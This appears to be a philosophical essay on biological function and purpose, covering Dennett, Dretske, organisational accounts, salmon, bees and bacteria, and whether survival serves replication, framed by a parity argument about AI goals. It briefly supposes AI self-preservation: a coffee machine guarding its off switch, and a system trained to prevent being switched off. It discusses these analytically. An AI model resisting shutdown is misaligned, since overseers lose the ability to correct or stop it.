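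Karen Neander replied that selection does help explain traits when its effects accumulate. For example, a better eye might require two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, in a population with a million births per generation. Once selection has spread the first mutation to every member, about one newborn per generation will also have the second, whereas if only one newborn per generation carried the first, the combination would take about a million generations to appear. By removing animals that lack the first mutation, selection makes the second far more likely to occur in an animal that can use it.

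Nanay does not reject this reply, and in other work he has argued against Sober. He objects that Dennett's argument depends on a controversial claim, but concedes that Dennett may not need to explain individuals. Even if selection cannot explain why one particular cat has sharp teeth, it can explain why sharp teeth are common among cats. Likewise, the parity argument's second premise is about why self-maintenance exists in organisms generally, so the first objection does it little harm.

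The second, more interesting objection concerns how we sort things into types. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of its type, to open bottles. Similarly, a newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood. This explanation works only if the newborn's heart is of the same type as the earlier ones, so we need to know what makes something a heart. Nanay considers three answers.

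- **Function.** Hearts are the organs whose function is to pump blood. This is circular, since the function was what we wanted to explain.
- **Form.** Hearts have a certain shape and structure. But a fish's heart has one auricle and a frog's has two, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.
- **Descent.** Hearts are the organs that develop from copies of the same genes. But an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related in this way, and they are not the same type of thing.

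One could repair the third answer by counting only recent ancestors. Nanay objects that we have no independent way to define "recent". We group an eagle's eyes with the amphibian's eyes but not its wings with the amphibian's forelegs. The only difference, he argues, is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but stopped favouring forelimbs for walking. So we have again used function to decide which traits to group together.

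Neander and Rosenberg (2012) replied to Nanay in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions*. According to Capraru's *Note on the Individuation of Biological Traits* (2018), they propose that selection acts on lineages, which we can trace without first sorting traits by function, and Nanay answers that identifying a lineage raises the same problem. *Proper functions* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that Nanay has shown at most a harmless circularity in the definitions, but that relying on types at all leads to a regress, so a theory of function should not use types.

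A simpler answer may be to count only selection over, say, the last thousand generations for every trait. An eagle's wings would then have the function of flying and its eyes the function of seeing. Eyes have done the same job for much longer, but we would no longer need the amphibian's eyes to explain the eagle's. A thousand is an arbitrary number, and some cases near the boundary would have no clear answer. Dennett would hardly mind, since he thinks that functions change gradually and that there is often no fact about exactly when they change.

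Nanay concludes only that Dennett's way of establishing the symmetry fails. He says he has not shown that computers cannot think, or that their intentionality differs from ours. In his view, showing that the two are alike requires looking at how actual computers work. His contrast also depends on the programmer's design being enough to explain what a machine's states are for. That fits a payroll program better than a trained neural network, whose engineers often have to investigate what its internal states do.

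### Learning within a lifetime

Fred Dretske disagreed with Dennett for a different reason. He thought real meaning must help cause what a system does, and that the meaning of an artefact's states never does this. A coin detector responds to a coin's weight and size, and it would respond the same way whatever Q meant.

Learning seems to be different. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar, becomes sick and avoids striped caterpillars from then on. A brain state that indicates stripes now makes the bird turn away, because the bird itself became sick after eating something striped. What the brain state indicates therefore helps to explain what the bird does. If the bird had avoided stripes from birth, the explanation would lie in what happened to its ancestors.

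In a remark to Dennett, Dretske allowed that people could build an artefact that later acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when they finished building it. Training an AI network adjusts its connections according to how good its outputs are, so an internal state can come to control the output because of what it indicated. In this respect, a trained network resembles the bird more than the coin detector. But when engineers copy a trained network, the copy has the same connections as the original and none of its history. Dretske's view therefore seems to have the odd implication that the original's states could have a meaning of their own while the copy's did not. It is also hard to say whether training is part of a network's life or part of its manufacture.

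Dennett thinks Dretske is wrong to look for a threshold. He sees no reason why only individual learning should count if engineers or natural selection can produce the same internal structure. He agrees that learning is a good sign of what matters, the ability to respond flexibly to new situations. The title of the 1992 paper *Do-It-Yourself Understanding* is Dennett's name for what Dretske wanted.

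In a related dispute about functions, Ruth Millikan holds that a thing has a function only if it is in some sense a reproduction of earlier things. Justin Garson thinks a process can also create functions by merely keeping some items and discarding others, as brains do with connections between neurons. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends the reproduction requirement against him. If Garson is right, it is easier to see how training could give a network's states new functions.

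Even so, Dretske's view would not imply that a trained system has a stake in its survival. The bird learned from getting sick, which was bad for it before it learned anything about stripes. In training, people usually choose what counts as success. If they trained a system to detect and prevent attempts to switch it off, some of its states might come to be about being switched off, but it would not follow that being switched off was bad for the system.

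### Real purposes without an absolute source

Dennett's position can look inconsistent. "Derived" usually implies a source that has the thing originally, as when the sentence about rain gets its meaning from English speakers. But Dennett wrote in 1990 that there is "no need or room" for a more absolute kind of intentionality than ours. If our intentionality is derived from our genes, and genes do not have the original kind either, it is unclear what we derived it from.

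Dennett answers that meaning developed gradually out of processes that had none, as the zoo frogs' eyes gradually came to detect pellets. This makes sense, but it changes what "derived" means. For Searle, a meaning is derived if it depends on somebody else's mind, while for Dennett it is derived if it arose through a design process in which it served some other end. The coffee machine's goal is derived in both senses, but a salmon's goal of surviving is derived only in Dennett's. An opponent of parity could accept everything Dennett says about the salmon and still insist that only Searle's sense matters.

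Dennett would reply that designers have no special authority over what their products are for. In his 1990 paper on interpretation, he points out that an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a large boat, and when it is used that way, its inventors' intentions are only of historical interest. He adds that a robot may change so much in response to its surroundings that its engineers can no longer say what its states mean. So even a goal that came from someone else's mind need not remain that person's goal.

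By the same reasoning, if the designer does not settle what a mainframe is for, our genes do not settle what we are for. Dennett also warns against assuming that the question "What is it for?" must have a single right answer. He therefore cannot be cited as an authority for the claim that an organism's survival is really for its genes and only apparently for itself. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan, who also bases her theory of meaning on natural selection, traces her disagreement with Dennett partly to this freedom of interpretation. Her approach would suit the parity argument better, because on her view the history of selection settles what a trait is for.

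Dennett clearly favours the levelling-up reading of parity, though only for machines of some complexity. He says the meaning his imagined robot found in things would be "exactly as real as the meaning you enjoy", but he doesn't extend this to coin detectors, and he thinks plants never reach the robot's level. He also says people can transcend their genes through experience and culture. A monk's vocation is still his own even though it does nothing to spread his genes. Presumably Dennett would say the same of a robot that left its sleeping owner to pursue some other cause.

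## Whether self-maintenance theories can account for reproduction and self-sacrifice

Dennett can accept purposes that have nothing to do with staying alive, such as a monk's vocation. Theories that base purpose on self-maintenance have trouble with much more ordinary cases. The organisational account of functions can easily explain the function of hearts, which help to maintain the organism that maintains them. But sperm does nothing to keep a male salmon alive, producing milk uses a mother's energy, and a honeybee dies when she stings a mammal.

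### Traits that help someone else

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, state the account as three conditions. A trait has a function if and only if it belongs to a system for which all of these hold:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation constrains the processes that produce and maintain the trait.
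3. The system has closure of constraints.

A male salmon produces sperm, which does not help maintain him. The sperm helps create his offspring, but they did not produce it. Sperm therefore does not meet all three conditions for any single fish, so the account seems to imply that sperm has no function. The philosopher Craig Delancey raised this objection in 2006.

The problem extends beyond reproductive organs. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, give the example of greylag geese, which call to stop their young from trying to fly too early. The calls are useless to the parent, but it would be odd to say they have no function.

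Self-sacrifice is harder still to explain, because the trait harms the animal that has it. In *A Tricky Trait*, a paper about how to define venom, Jackson and Fry (2016) write that the organisational approach "appears to come apart" when an organism compromises its own maintenance to maximise its fitness. Their examples are brooding octopuses that starve, worker bees that die defending the hive, and male antechinuses whose own hormones kill them. They prefer to define a function as a contribution to fitness. Enactivists reject their assumption that the general goal of every organism is to maximise its inclusive fitness, but still have to explain these examples.

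On the self-maintenance account, a heart that stops has failed because the organism needs it to exist. Taken literally, this reasoning has the strange implication that the hormones that destroy a spawning salmon have failed too. It also implies that the castrated kokanee that lived for years longer and left no young was healthier than the fish that spawned.

### Reproduction as secondary

Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of their definition of life. A thing has to exist as a unit before it can produce another like it, so they regarded reproduction as secondary to self-production. A sterile mule, for example, is still alive.

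Moreno (2019), in *The Origin of a Trans-Generational Organization in the Phenomenon of Biogenesis*, describes how closely reproduction depends on metabolism. Before a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA and moves the copies to opposite ends of the cell. A protein called FtsZ then forms a ring around the middle, where the cell will split. The ring does not help keep the cell alive, but it can form only if the cell is already making proteins.

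This answer works for the sterile worker, which only lacks the ability to reproduce, something Maturana and Varela considered optional. It works less well for the salmon and the bursting bacterium. A baker has to heat the oven before baking bread, but that doesn't make the bread less important than the hot oven. Defenders of the parity argument agree that a salmon has to stay alive until it spawns.

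It is unclear whether self-maintenance came before reproduction in anything more complex than the earliest cells. Moreno argues that a complex self-maintaining system would have been fragile, because small errors accumulate and even a slight one could break the circle of processes that keeps the system going. Systems that produced similar copies of themselves could lose some copies without losing the design. If this is right, a bacterium can maintain itself today only because a long line of cells reproduced before it.

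Saborido and colleagues go further, arguing that in the simplest cases, successful self-maintenance normally leads to reproduction. A simple chemical system that replaces its components faster than they decay will grow and eventually divide, and one that replaces them more slowly will fall apart. A system will maintain itself without reproducing only if the two rates happen to match.

### Two kinds of function

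Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin tried to cover reproduction with a broader definition, under which a trait has a function if its effect helps produce the same type of trait again. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the heart in existence. Semen fertilises an egg, which eventually leads to a new male with semen of his own. Saborido and colleagues point out that a tumour also promotes its own growth, so a definition like this may give tumours a function.

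Delancey's objection was that the definition hides a large difference. The heart sustains itself within one animal, whereas semen leads to different semen in another animal. He proposed two definitions instead:

- A trait has a **self-sustaining** function when its effect is needed to sustain that very trait.
- A trait has a **self-reproducing** function when its effect is needed to establish another trait of the same type, whether in the same organism or in another of the same kind.

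"Needed" is too strong if it means indispensable. Jackson and Fry note that organisms often survive the loss of a working part, and a colony can usually survive losing one sting. Delancey softens the requirement by saying that it holds under certain circumstances.

On Delancey's definitions, a salmon's stomach has a self-sustaining function and its ovaries have a self-reproducing one. The definition of a self-reproducing function also seems to cover the sting of a honeybee worker with no daughters. It protects the nest, where the queen lays eggs that develop into new workers with stings, and Delancey does not require the new stings to belong to the worker's own offspring. Likewise, a bacterium that bursts helps save neighbours that can make the same membrane-breaking protein.

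This supplies the missing functions, but it gives reproduction a purpose that does not come from self-maintenance. Enactivists rely on the claim that an organism's other goals come from its need to maintain itself to distinguish a bacterium looking for sugar from Russell's coffee machine. On Delancey's account, that claim is true of feeding but not of spawning. He also gives no way to decide which function should take priority when the same hormones ripen a salmon's eggs and ruin its liver.

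### One organisation across generations

Delancey preferred two definitions partly because they were simpler than the extra theory a single definition would require. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard, for example, had proposed that species and reproductive lineages maintain themselves much as organisms do, with sperm as one of their working parts. Delancey replied that a species has no clear boundary or stable form. Saborido and colleagues think an ecosystem is a better candidate, since its members depend on one another. But they see no need to settle the matter, and they think sperm gets its function from something much smaller.

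Saborido and colleagues start from the fact that self-maintenance takes time. Lungs contribute within seconds, while a stomach may take days. Over longer periods an organism replaces its matter and often changes its form. If every stage of an animal were a separate system, its stomach would always help a later system, never the one that produced it, and nothing would ever maintain itself. So there must be some reason to treat the stages as one system. Saborido and colleagues propose that two stages belong to the same self-maintaining organisation if the earlier one passed its organisation on to the later one through a continuous material connection.

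Parents and offspring pass this test. The philosopher James Griesemer had already emphasised that reproduction involves a "material overlap", in which parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. A salmon's egg, for instance, is a living cell from the mother's body, with working membranes and enzymes. Parent and offspring therefore make up one longer-lasting organisation that maintains itself beyond a single lifetime through reproduction. Whether to consider one fish or both is "only a question of 'zooming'", and sperm and eggs meet all three conditions when we consider parent and offspring together.

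This argument works well for the spawning salmon, whose death ends one stage of an organisation that continues in the eggs. It is less convincing when parent and offspring live side by side. An adult deer replaces the fawn it used to be, but it can compete with its own fawn for food. Moreno, who helped devise the argument, writes in his 2019 paper that reproduction is a duplication rather than a form of self-maintenance, since it ends with two separate systems whose fates can differ. Elsewhere in the paper he still calls reproduction a way of maintaining an organisation by spreading it.

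Moreno's solution is a feedback between individuals and the type they belong to. Each individual that reproduces adds to a lineage of similar individuals, and the lineage keeps that type of organisation in existence. The FtsZ ring does not directly help the dividing cell, but bacteria have it because cells with the ring left descendants with the same organisation.

Moreno calls reproduction "dysfunctional" for the individual, since it uses resources and gives nothing back. A reproducing system can persist only because reproduction ends and its normal metabolism recovers. Moreno is writing about very simple cells, but his claim is awkward when applied to Pacific salmon, which never recover from spawning. It implies that their last weeks are dysfunctional for the fish throughout and functional only for the lineage.

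Mossio and Pontarotti (2019), in *Conserving Functions across Generations*, apply the same approach to heredity. They define it as the conservation across generations of constraints that belong to an organism's closure, so it can include more than DNA, such as the working membranes in an egg. Gravity also stays the same across generations, but it is part of the environment because no organism helps to maintain it. Enactivists can therefore offer an alternative to Dawkins's view of what lasts, in which an organisation continues and genes are one part of it, though the individual salmon is temporary on either view.

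### Where the larger self ends

Saborido and colleagues discuss reproduction, not self-sacrifice. To extend their answer to animals that die for relatives, an enactivist would have to find a suitable larger system in each case:

| Case | Trait | Effect on the individual | Larger system it might help to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning salmon | Hormone surge | Death within weeks | Parent and offspring |
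| Honeybee worker | Barbed sting | Death after stinging a mammal | The colony |
| Bursting *E. coli* | Membrane-breaking protein | Death, often of a cell that was already doomed | Nearby cells of the same strain |

A honeybee colony is a promising candidate for a self-maintaining system. The queen lays eggs, while the workers feed her and the larvae and defend the nest, and neither queen nor workers can keep the colony going alone. Since its members live at the same time and do different jobs, a colony seems to fit the definition of closure better than a lineage does. Artiga and Martínez doubt that a lineage of birds has different working parts in the required sense. If the colony is a self-maintaining system, a worker's fatal sting helps to maintain it, much as skin cells protect the body by dying and forming a tough outer layer.

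The bacterium is a harder case. All the cells in its colony come from a recent common ancestor through an unbroken series of divisions, so they belong to one organisation by Saborido and colleagues' test. But the colicins released when a cell bursts kill closely related strains, and those rival cells are connected to it in the same way, only through an older ancestor. If the larger self includes them, the cell is attacking part of itself. The same reasoning makes all life with a common ancestor one self-maintaining organisation.

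Saborido and colleagues would say that the right scale depends on what we are trying to explain. That is reasonable when we choose between studying a fish and studying its family, but in the bacterium's case the explanation depends on who benefits. Hamilton's rule accounts for this. Under it, selection can favour bursting when it protects nearby cells but not when it protects the rival. An enactivist could draw the boundary in the same place, but only by borrowing it from evolutionary theory. Honeybee colonies are less of a problem because guard bees usually keep strangers out, so the colony itself helps maintain its boundary.

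### The collapse objection

Artiga and Martínez argue that once the organisational account includes lineages, it is no longer an alternative to etiological theories, which explain functions by history. On the definition they give, a trait has the function of producing an effect if it produced that effect in the organism's recent ancestors, and if this contributed to their fitness and so helps explain why the organism has the trait now.

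The main example is the semen of a living donkey. According to the extended account, it has a function because semen helps maintain the donkey lineage and the lineage produces semen. But this particular semen exists because *earlier* semen fertilised eggs, which is the explanation an etiological theory would give. It may never fertilise an egg itself, and even if it does, that will not explain why it exists.

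Supporters of the organisational account promised to base functions on what a trait does now. They complained that, on an etiological theory, the function of someone's heart depends on what other hearts did long ago and not on anything that this heart does. Artiga and Martínez do not find the complaint very serious, since a defective kidney has a function that it cannot perform, but they argue that the complaint applies equally to the organisational account of semen.

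One way for self-maintenance theories to account for reproduction is to treat all the semen in a lineage as a single trait, spread across many animals and generations. A man would then have a different heart from his father but the same sperm, which Artiga and Martínez consider "outlandish". Saborido and colleagues had already accepted something close to this in 2011, when they wrote that reproductive traits in parent and offspring can count as the same trait if, and possibly only if, self-maintenance is the criterion of identity.

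Artiga and Martínez then extend the objection to every other trait. Donkey hearts have also helped maintain the lineage, and the lineage has produced new hearts. They see no principled reason to explain semen by the lineage but hearts by the individual. This step is weaker, because a heart helps maintain its own donkey regardless of what hearts did in the past. An organisational theorist could apply the same definition to the individual and the lineage, and say that the heart has a function in both. Artiga and Martínez briefly consider a similar reply and doubt that it is a comfortable position, though they allow that it may be worth exploring.

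The objection also supports gene-centred biology less than it may appear to. Artiga and Martínez say that their definition is compatible with a selection-based theory of functions but does not commit them to one. Suppose that all donkeys had always had equally good semen. There would have been no variation for selection to act on, but donkeys would still have semen because it had enabled earlier donkeys to reproduce. The extended organisational account therefore depends on a history of successful reproduction, but not necessarily on competition between genes.

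This kind of history gives sensible results in all three cases. Salmon have their fatal hormone surge because it helped earlier salmon to spawn. A worker bee probably has no ancestors that died stinging mammals, but the stings of earlier workers protected the queens she descends from. The bacterium can burst because earlier bursts saved cells it descends from. But the explanation now depends on the lineage's past, and the organism's present efforts to stay alive play no part in it.

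### Several goals instead of one

Rama argues in *Autonomy and Development* against deriving all of an organism's goals from self-maintenance. Rama calls it "almost trivial" that living systems have to persist in order to exist. Stretching the word "maintenance" to cover populations and lineages, or even the moon, does not explain why an organism changes in one way rather than another.

Rama is mainly concerned with development. He distinguishes what an organism can do to maintain its present organisation from the different organisations it could come to have. For example, a female honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker, depending on how the workers feed her. Either kind of adult can maintain herself, so the larva's need to stay alive does not explain which she becomes. Rama also cites Laura Nuño de la Rosa's argument that reproduction has goals "irreducible to the goals of self-generation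 and self-maintenance".

A salmon would then have at least three goals: to develop, to maintain itself and to reproduce. These goals are mostly compatible while it feeds at sea but conflict when it spawns. This describes the salmon more naturally than saying that it was only trying to survive and failed in the end, or that it survives in its eggs.

It is not obvious how to describe a bursting bacterium in these terms, since it is not developing, maintaining itself or reproducing. Adding a fourth goal of helping relatives would cover both this case and the sterile worker. But all the goals would then contribute to inclusive fitness, and Jackson and Fry could reasonably ask why there should be a list at all. Rama could answer that goals can be distinct even if they share an evolutionary explanation, just as eating and sleeping are different activities even if both evolved because they increased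 fitness. However, he does not claim to have a full theory of developmental goals, and a list alone does not explain what makes something a goal.

### What the successful version covers

Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, examines two versions of the organisational approach. The minimal version describes an organism whose parts keep the same relations to one another. Cuciniello argues that this version explains purpose as part of the natural world, and defends it against an objection from the philosopher Thomas Teufel.

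Teufel's objection concerns Kant's idea that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. A whole organism must exist before it can affect its parts. For the organism to have produced itself, the changed parts must then make up the same whole. But a whole with different parts seems to be a different whole. Cuciniello replies that the relevant whole is the set of relations between the organism's constraints. A cell can replace all its enzymes and membrane molecules while enzymes, membranes and ribosomes continue to depend on one another in the same way.

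The reply works only while those relations stay the same, and Cuciniello concludes that the minimal version covers only physiological self-maintenance. Supporters describe their own work in similar terms. Bich, for example, says his approach focuses mainly on the physiology and behaviour of living systems rather than their evolution. Such an account fits a salmon feeding at sea, a worker bee before she stings and a bacterium before its colicin genes turn on. It explains much less about what happens next, when the salmon's organs stop maintaining one another or the bacterium makes the protein that will break its membrane.

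The other version gives a larger role to regulation, which can change an organism's organisation as well as stabilise it. Bich and Derek Skillings use it to explain development. They hold that a tadpole maintains itself at every stage while regulating its own changes, and deny that it is aiming to become a frog. As Cuciniello points out, this makes it puzzling that the tadpole dismantles the gills and tail it has been using. Something besides its present needs must help determine which changes its regulatory systems bring about.

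Cuciniello warns that if these systems work this way because they evolved to, regulation may establish goals "on behalf of natural selection". The bursting bacterium is a clear example, since the delay that lets it build up toxin helps the surviving cells but not the bacterium itself.

Cuciniello tentatively suggests solving this problem by seeing each organism as part of a larger organised system, perhaps its lineage. Organisms also influence their own evolution, for example by changing their surroundings, so selection need not simply impose their goals on them. Kant might have approved, since his idea of a natural purpose included reproduction. But Cuciniello acknowledges that the proposal needs a fuller defence.

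### Whose survival is it?

Self-maintenance theories can explain sacrifice more easily if they treat the lineage, rather than the individual organism, as what maintains itself. But then a salmon is to its lineage roughly what a heart is to a salmon. The salmon's survival helps maintain the lineage, which can do without the salmon once it has spawned. This is very close to the second premise of the parity argument, with the lineage's organisation in place of the genes.

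A lineage also lacks much of what made the enactivist case attractive. Weber and Varela describe the organism as "an autonomous center of concern" with an interior perspective. A salmon's nervous system detects injury and directs its escape from a seal, but nothing comparable coordinates a line of salmon over thousands of years. A honeybee colony is a more plausible centre of activity, because the bees jointly regulate the nest's temperature and choose where to build a new one. But if the colony's survival is the purpose that counts, a worker's own survival is still only a contribution to it.

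Enactivists could refuse to enlarge the self and keep the individual's survival as its constitutive purpose. But this brings back the odd verdict on the kokanee, and it leaves sperm without a function unless enactivists also adopt something like Delancey's second definition.

Defenders of self-maintenance theories could also say that one self-maintaining system can be part of another. A liver cell maintains itself and helps maintain the body, and maintaining the body may sometimes require the cell to die. Similarly, a worker bee's metabolism is part of what makes her a living bee and is also useful to the colony. This view seems to fit the biology better than treating either the individual or the group as the only real self. It allows the individual's survival to be both constitutive and instrumental.

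But it does not support Jaeger's claim that an organism's primary goal is to continue existing. Self-maintenance explains why a salmon needs food and why a wound is bad for it, but not why the salmon swims upriver to spawn, or why its survival should take priority over its eggs when it cannot provide for both.

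## Whether an origin in selection makes survival merely instrumental

A salmon's body keeps itself in repair for years and then stops, and natural selection explains why it stops when it does. It is tempting to conclude that the salmon's survival was for its genes all along. But "self-maintenance is for replication" can mean at least three things:

1. Organisms maintain themselves as they do because this helped their ancestors' genes to replicate.
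2. An organism maintains itself in order to replicate its genes, much as someone might save money in order to buy a house.
3. Genes have an end of their own, and the organism's self-maintenance serves it, much as a night guard serves the owner of a warehouse.

The salmon, the worker bees and the bursting bacteria are good evidence for the claim about history, but they don't show that any organism aims at replication or that genes have goals.

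The difference matters because the survival of Russell's coffee machine and that of the salmon could both be "instrumental" and have very little in common. The machine works out that it should guard its switch, and a person wants the coffee, but nobody selected the machine for guarding the switch. Selection shaped the salmon's habits of feeding and escaping, but the salmon has worked nothing out, and nobody wants the result.

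What must be true for the parity argument to work therefore depends on which objection it is meant to answer. Bekkers and Ciaunica object that an AI's goal was imposed on it from outside, and the history of selection may be enough to answer them. If the objection is instead that the machine values survival only as a step towards getting coffee, the parity argument works only if the salmon values survival only as a step towards replication. Parity answers the objection that the machine serves somebody else's end only if genes have ends.

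### How a trait works and why it evolved

Enactivists can borrow biology's distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, recounts how the biologist Ernst Mayr used it in 1961 to explain why a warbler left his New Hampshire porch for the south on the night of 25 August. The proximate explanation is what happened in the bird, such as its response to the changing season, and the ultimate explanation is that its ancestors inherited the same habit and reproduced successfully. Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about a behaviour: how it works, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved from earlier forms, and what it contributes to survival and reproduction.

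One explanation of why a salmon bolts from a seal describes the salmon's eyes, nerves and muscles, and another describes its ancestors. Both can be true, so a fact about its ancestors doesn't seem to settle what the salmon is trying to do now.

This is right, but distinguishing the two questions does not show which of them is about purpose. In 1961 Mayr thought that neither was. On Woodford's reading, Mayr's "why" question is just a "how" question about a longer period, and the warbler has no goal. An enactivist who uses Mayr to reject the genes' purpose would therefore have to give up the bird's purpose too. Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that by 1992 Mayr was calling the salmon's return journey goal-directed, because an evolved program guides it and it ends when the fish reaches the stream where it hatched. On this later view the goal belongs to the living fish,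 although the goal is not survival.

A behaviour's goal can also differ from the effect that selection favoured. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which one can check with artificial lamps. He took the function of the movement to be maintaining their oxygen supply. Okasha accepts the general point but thinks the advantage is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either account, selection favoured following the light because of something else that varied with it.

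Survival, though, is a step toward replication, not just something that accompanies it. Okasha notes that when one effect leads to another that is useful, the earlier effect is useful too, so which one we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Eating keeps a salmon alive, which lets it spawn, and nothing in that sequence makes it more accurate to say that eating is for spawning than that eating is for surviving. The parity argument is stronger in the last weeks of the salmon's life, when what helps it spawn also kills it, and selection has plainly favoured spawning.

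### Motives and effects

In her angry 1979 article *Gene-juggling*, the philosopher Mary Midgley accused Dawkins of confusing the motives of animals with the evolutionary effects of what they do. A robin that drives off an intruder may cause the other bird to starve, but it hasn't considered this and "just wants the place clear".

Midgley was still making the point decades later in *The Mythology of Selfishness*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. The male purple emperor butterfly feeds on carrion and dung, which may replace sodium that it used up in mating. Midgley made fun of the idea of the butterfly "resolutely taking its medicine". Its own purpose has to do with what it wants, which is presumably the dung, and it knows nothing about the evolutionary function of its diet.

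Dawkins (1981) replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* that he had never been talking about motives. Biologists call an act selfish or altruistic purely because of its effect on the chances of survival. An oak would count as altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than would suit it best and so let light through to the saplings around it. He also described large fish that let smaller ones clean inside their mouths and then swim away uneaten. This can evolve if both kinds of fish keep returning to the same spot, because the large fish can then use the same cleaner again. The biologist works out this future benefit, but the fish don't need to.

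In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper but kept her objection. She argued that when biologists talk about mechanisms, they are usually relating a part to a whole organism, and the purpose is the organism's survival or some other benefit to it. A heart, for example, is a mechanism for keeping an animal alive. For the whole animal to be a machine for its genes, the genes would have to be able to have a purpose, but she had written that "there are no selves in the DNA" in 1979.

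Dawkins won the argument about what he had meant by "selfish", but his defence does not help the parity argument. If "for the preservation of DNA" only describes effects, it is compatible with survival being the salmon's own purpose, just as the fact that a butterfly gets sodium from dung is compatible with its taste for dung.

Enactivists, too, can draw only partial support from Midgley. Her clearest examples of purposes are wants, and a bacterium presumably wants nothing. When she does say that all organisms strive, she lists reproduction among the things they strive for, along with survival, health and general fulfilment.

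### Carrying out old dispositions

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that people mistake evolution's "goal" for the animal's goal because selection and animal behaviour both involve feedback. Selection makes designs that work well more common, while feedback systems inside animals steer them towards food or warmth. In their view, animals have dispositions that worked in ancestral conditions, and these work now only so far as conditions are still similar. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea. Beside a brightly lit hotel, they crawl inland and die.

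It would be odd to say that these turtles are trying to replicate their genes and doing it badly, and just as odd to say that they are trying to survive. If carrying out a disposition means that they don't have replication as a goal, it seems to mean that they don't have survival as a goal either. Enactivists can answer that survival is a goal because of how the animal is organised, whether or not the animal has it in mind, but a Darwinian can then say the same about replication.

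An experimenter can test whether an animal does something as a means to an end by making the end unappealing and seeing whether the animal continues. Okasha describes a test of this kind, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat presses a lever for a reward. If the rat keeps pressing after the reward becomes unappealing, Dickinson counts the behaviour as habitual rather than goal-directed.

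The castrated kokanee, which lived on although they could never breed, are not a clean version of this test, because the operation also removed the source of the hormones that start the final decline. A coffee machine with a broken coffee sensor would also keep protecting its switch. People are a cleaner test because they can know that they are unlikely to reproduce. A man who has had a vasectomy knows that he will probably have no more children, and he still looks both ways before crossing the road. For him, at least, survival is not just a means to replication. In most species the question may have no answer, because nothing in the animal represents either survival or replication as an end.

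### Organisms as if they were maximising fitness

Biologists nevertheless routinely talk, with reason, about what animals are trying to achieve. In Okasha's example, a biologist might say that honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs because they want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. "Goal" here means evolutionary function, and Okasha does not think that a bee really wants anything. But a function belongs to a single trait, while a goal belongs to the whole animal, so talking about goals assumes that the animal's traits all contribute to one overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose.

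What benefits genes sometimes harms the organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that prevent the production of sperm carrying a Y. These males make far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly but helps that chromosome spread. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle. Someone who assumed that everything the ant does is for its own benefit would misunderstand this behavior.

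Such cases are exceptions, because organisms can suppress conflict between their genes. But the fly makes it harder to believe that the body serves an end set by its genes. What helps some of the fly's genes replicate does not help others, so it is unclear which genes its body would serve.

Unity of purpose also gives the Darwinian a strong argument against the enactivist. If we look for the one goal that makes the best sense of all of an organism's traits, inclusive fitness is a better candidate than survival. It accounts for all of them, including a salmon's eggs and a bee's sting, which survival explains poorly.

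Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain when organisms should look as if they maximise inclusive fitness. They start with the number of offspring an individual would have without any social interaction. They add to this the individual's effects on everyone's offspring, including its own, each weighted by relatedness. The calculation is simple if the effects are additive. Suppose an animal would raise five young alone, and each helper enables it to raise one more. With two helpers it raises seven, and each helper is credited with one.

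But suppose two helpers together add three young, because one can stand guard while the other hunts. It is then unclear which helper should get credit for the third, so inclusive fitness has no obvious value. Levin and Grafen accept this difficulty but argue that inclusive fitness is still a good approximation and that biologists could hardly study social behaviour without it. Counting each animal's actual offspring, including those it owes to helpers, predicts changes in gene frequency in more situations than inclusive fitness does. But an animal can't control how many helpers it has, so it couldn't appear to be pursuing that total.

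Woodford quotes the mathematical biologists Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak and the biologist E. O. Wilson, who deny that evolution generally maximises inclusive fitness or anything else.

Even where the approximation is excellent, it describes only how organisms appear. Dawkins compares this to a man who throws a ball in the air and catches it as if he had solved a set of differential equations, though nobody thinks he has. Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is more than a figure of speech, because it captures a real pattern in nature. This is still a weaker claim than saying that a salmon survives in order to spread its genes.

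### Reproduction as the real end

Some Darwinians say that reproductive success really is an organism's end, not just that organisms behave as if it were. Woodford's main example is Alan Grafen, in his earlier work. Grafen interprets a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher as showing that selection always pushes average fitness upwards and has no other systematic tendency to improve anything. Over many generations, an organism's parts come to work together to promote fitness. Good design is therefore whatever raises an individual's fitness, and "not the individual's longevity, or happiness". On this view, an organism's survival matters only so far as it contributes to its reproductive success.

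Woodford replies that warblers fly south to find insects, and that nothing more needs saying about what the journey is for. If someone insists that finding insects must be for reproduction, we can ask what reproduction is for. If the answer is spreading genes, we can ask the same question about that. Woodford prefers the approach of the philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot, who identify purposes by looking at the typical life cycle of a species. Calling the warbler's flight "migration" already places it in that cycle. We therefore have to know what warblers do before we can ask how they came to do it. Foot compares a description of a species to a still from the moving picture of its evolution.

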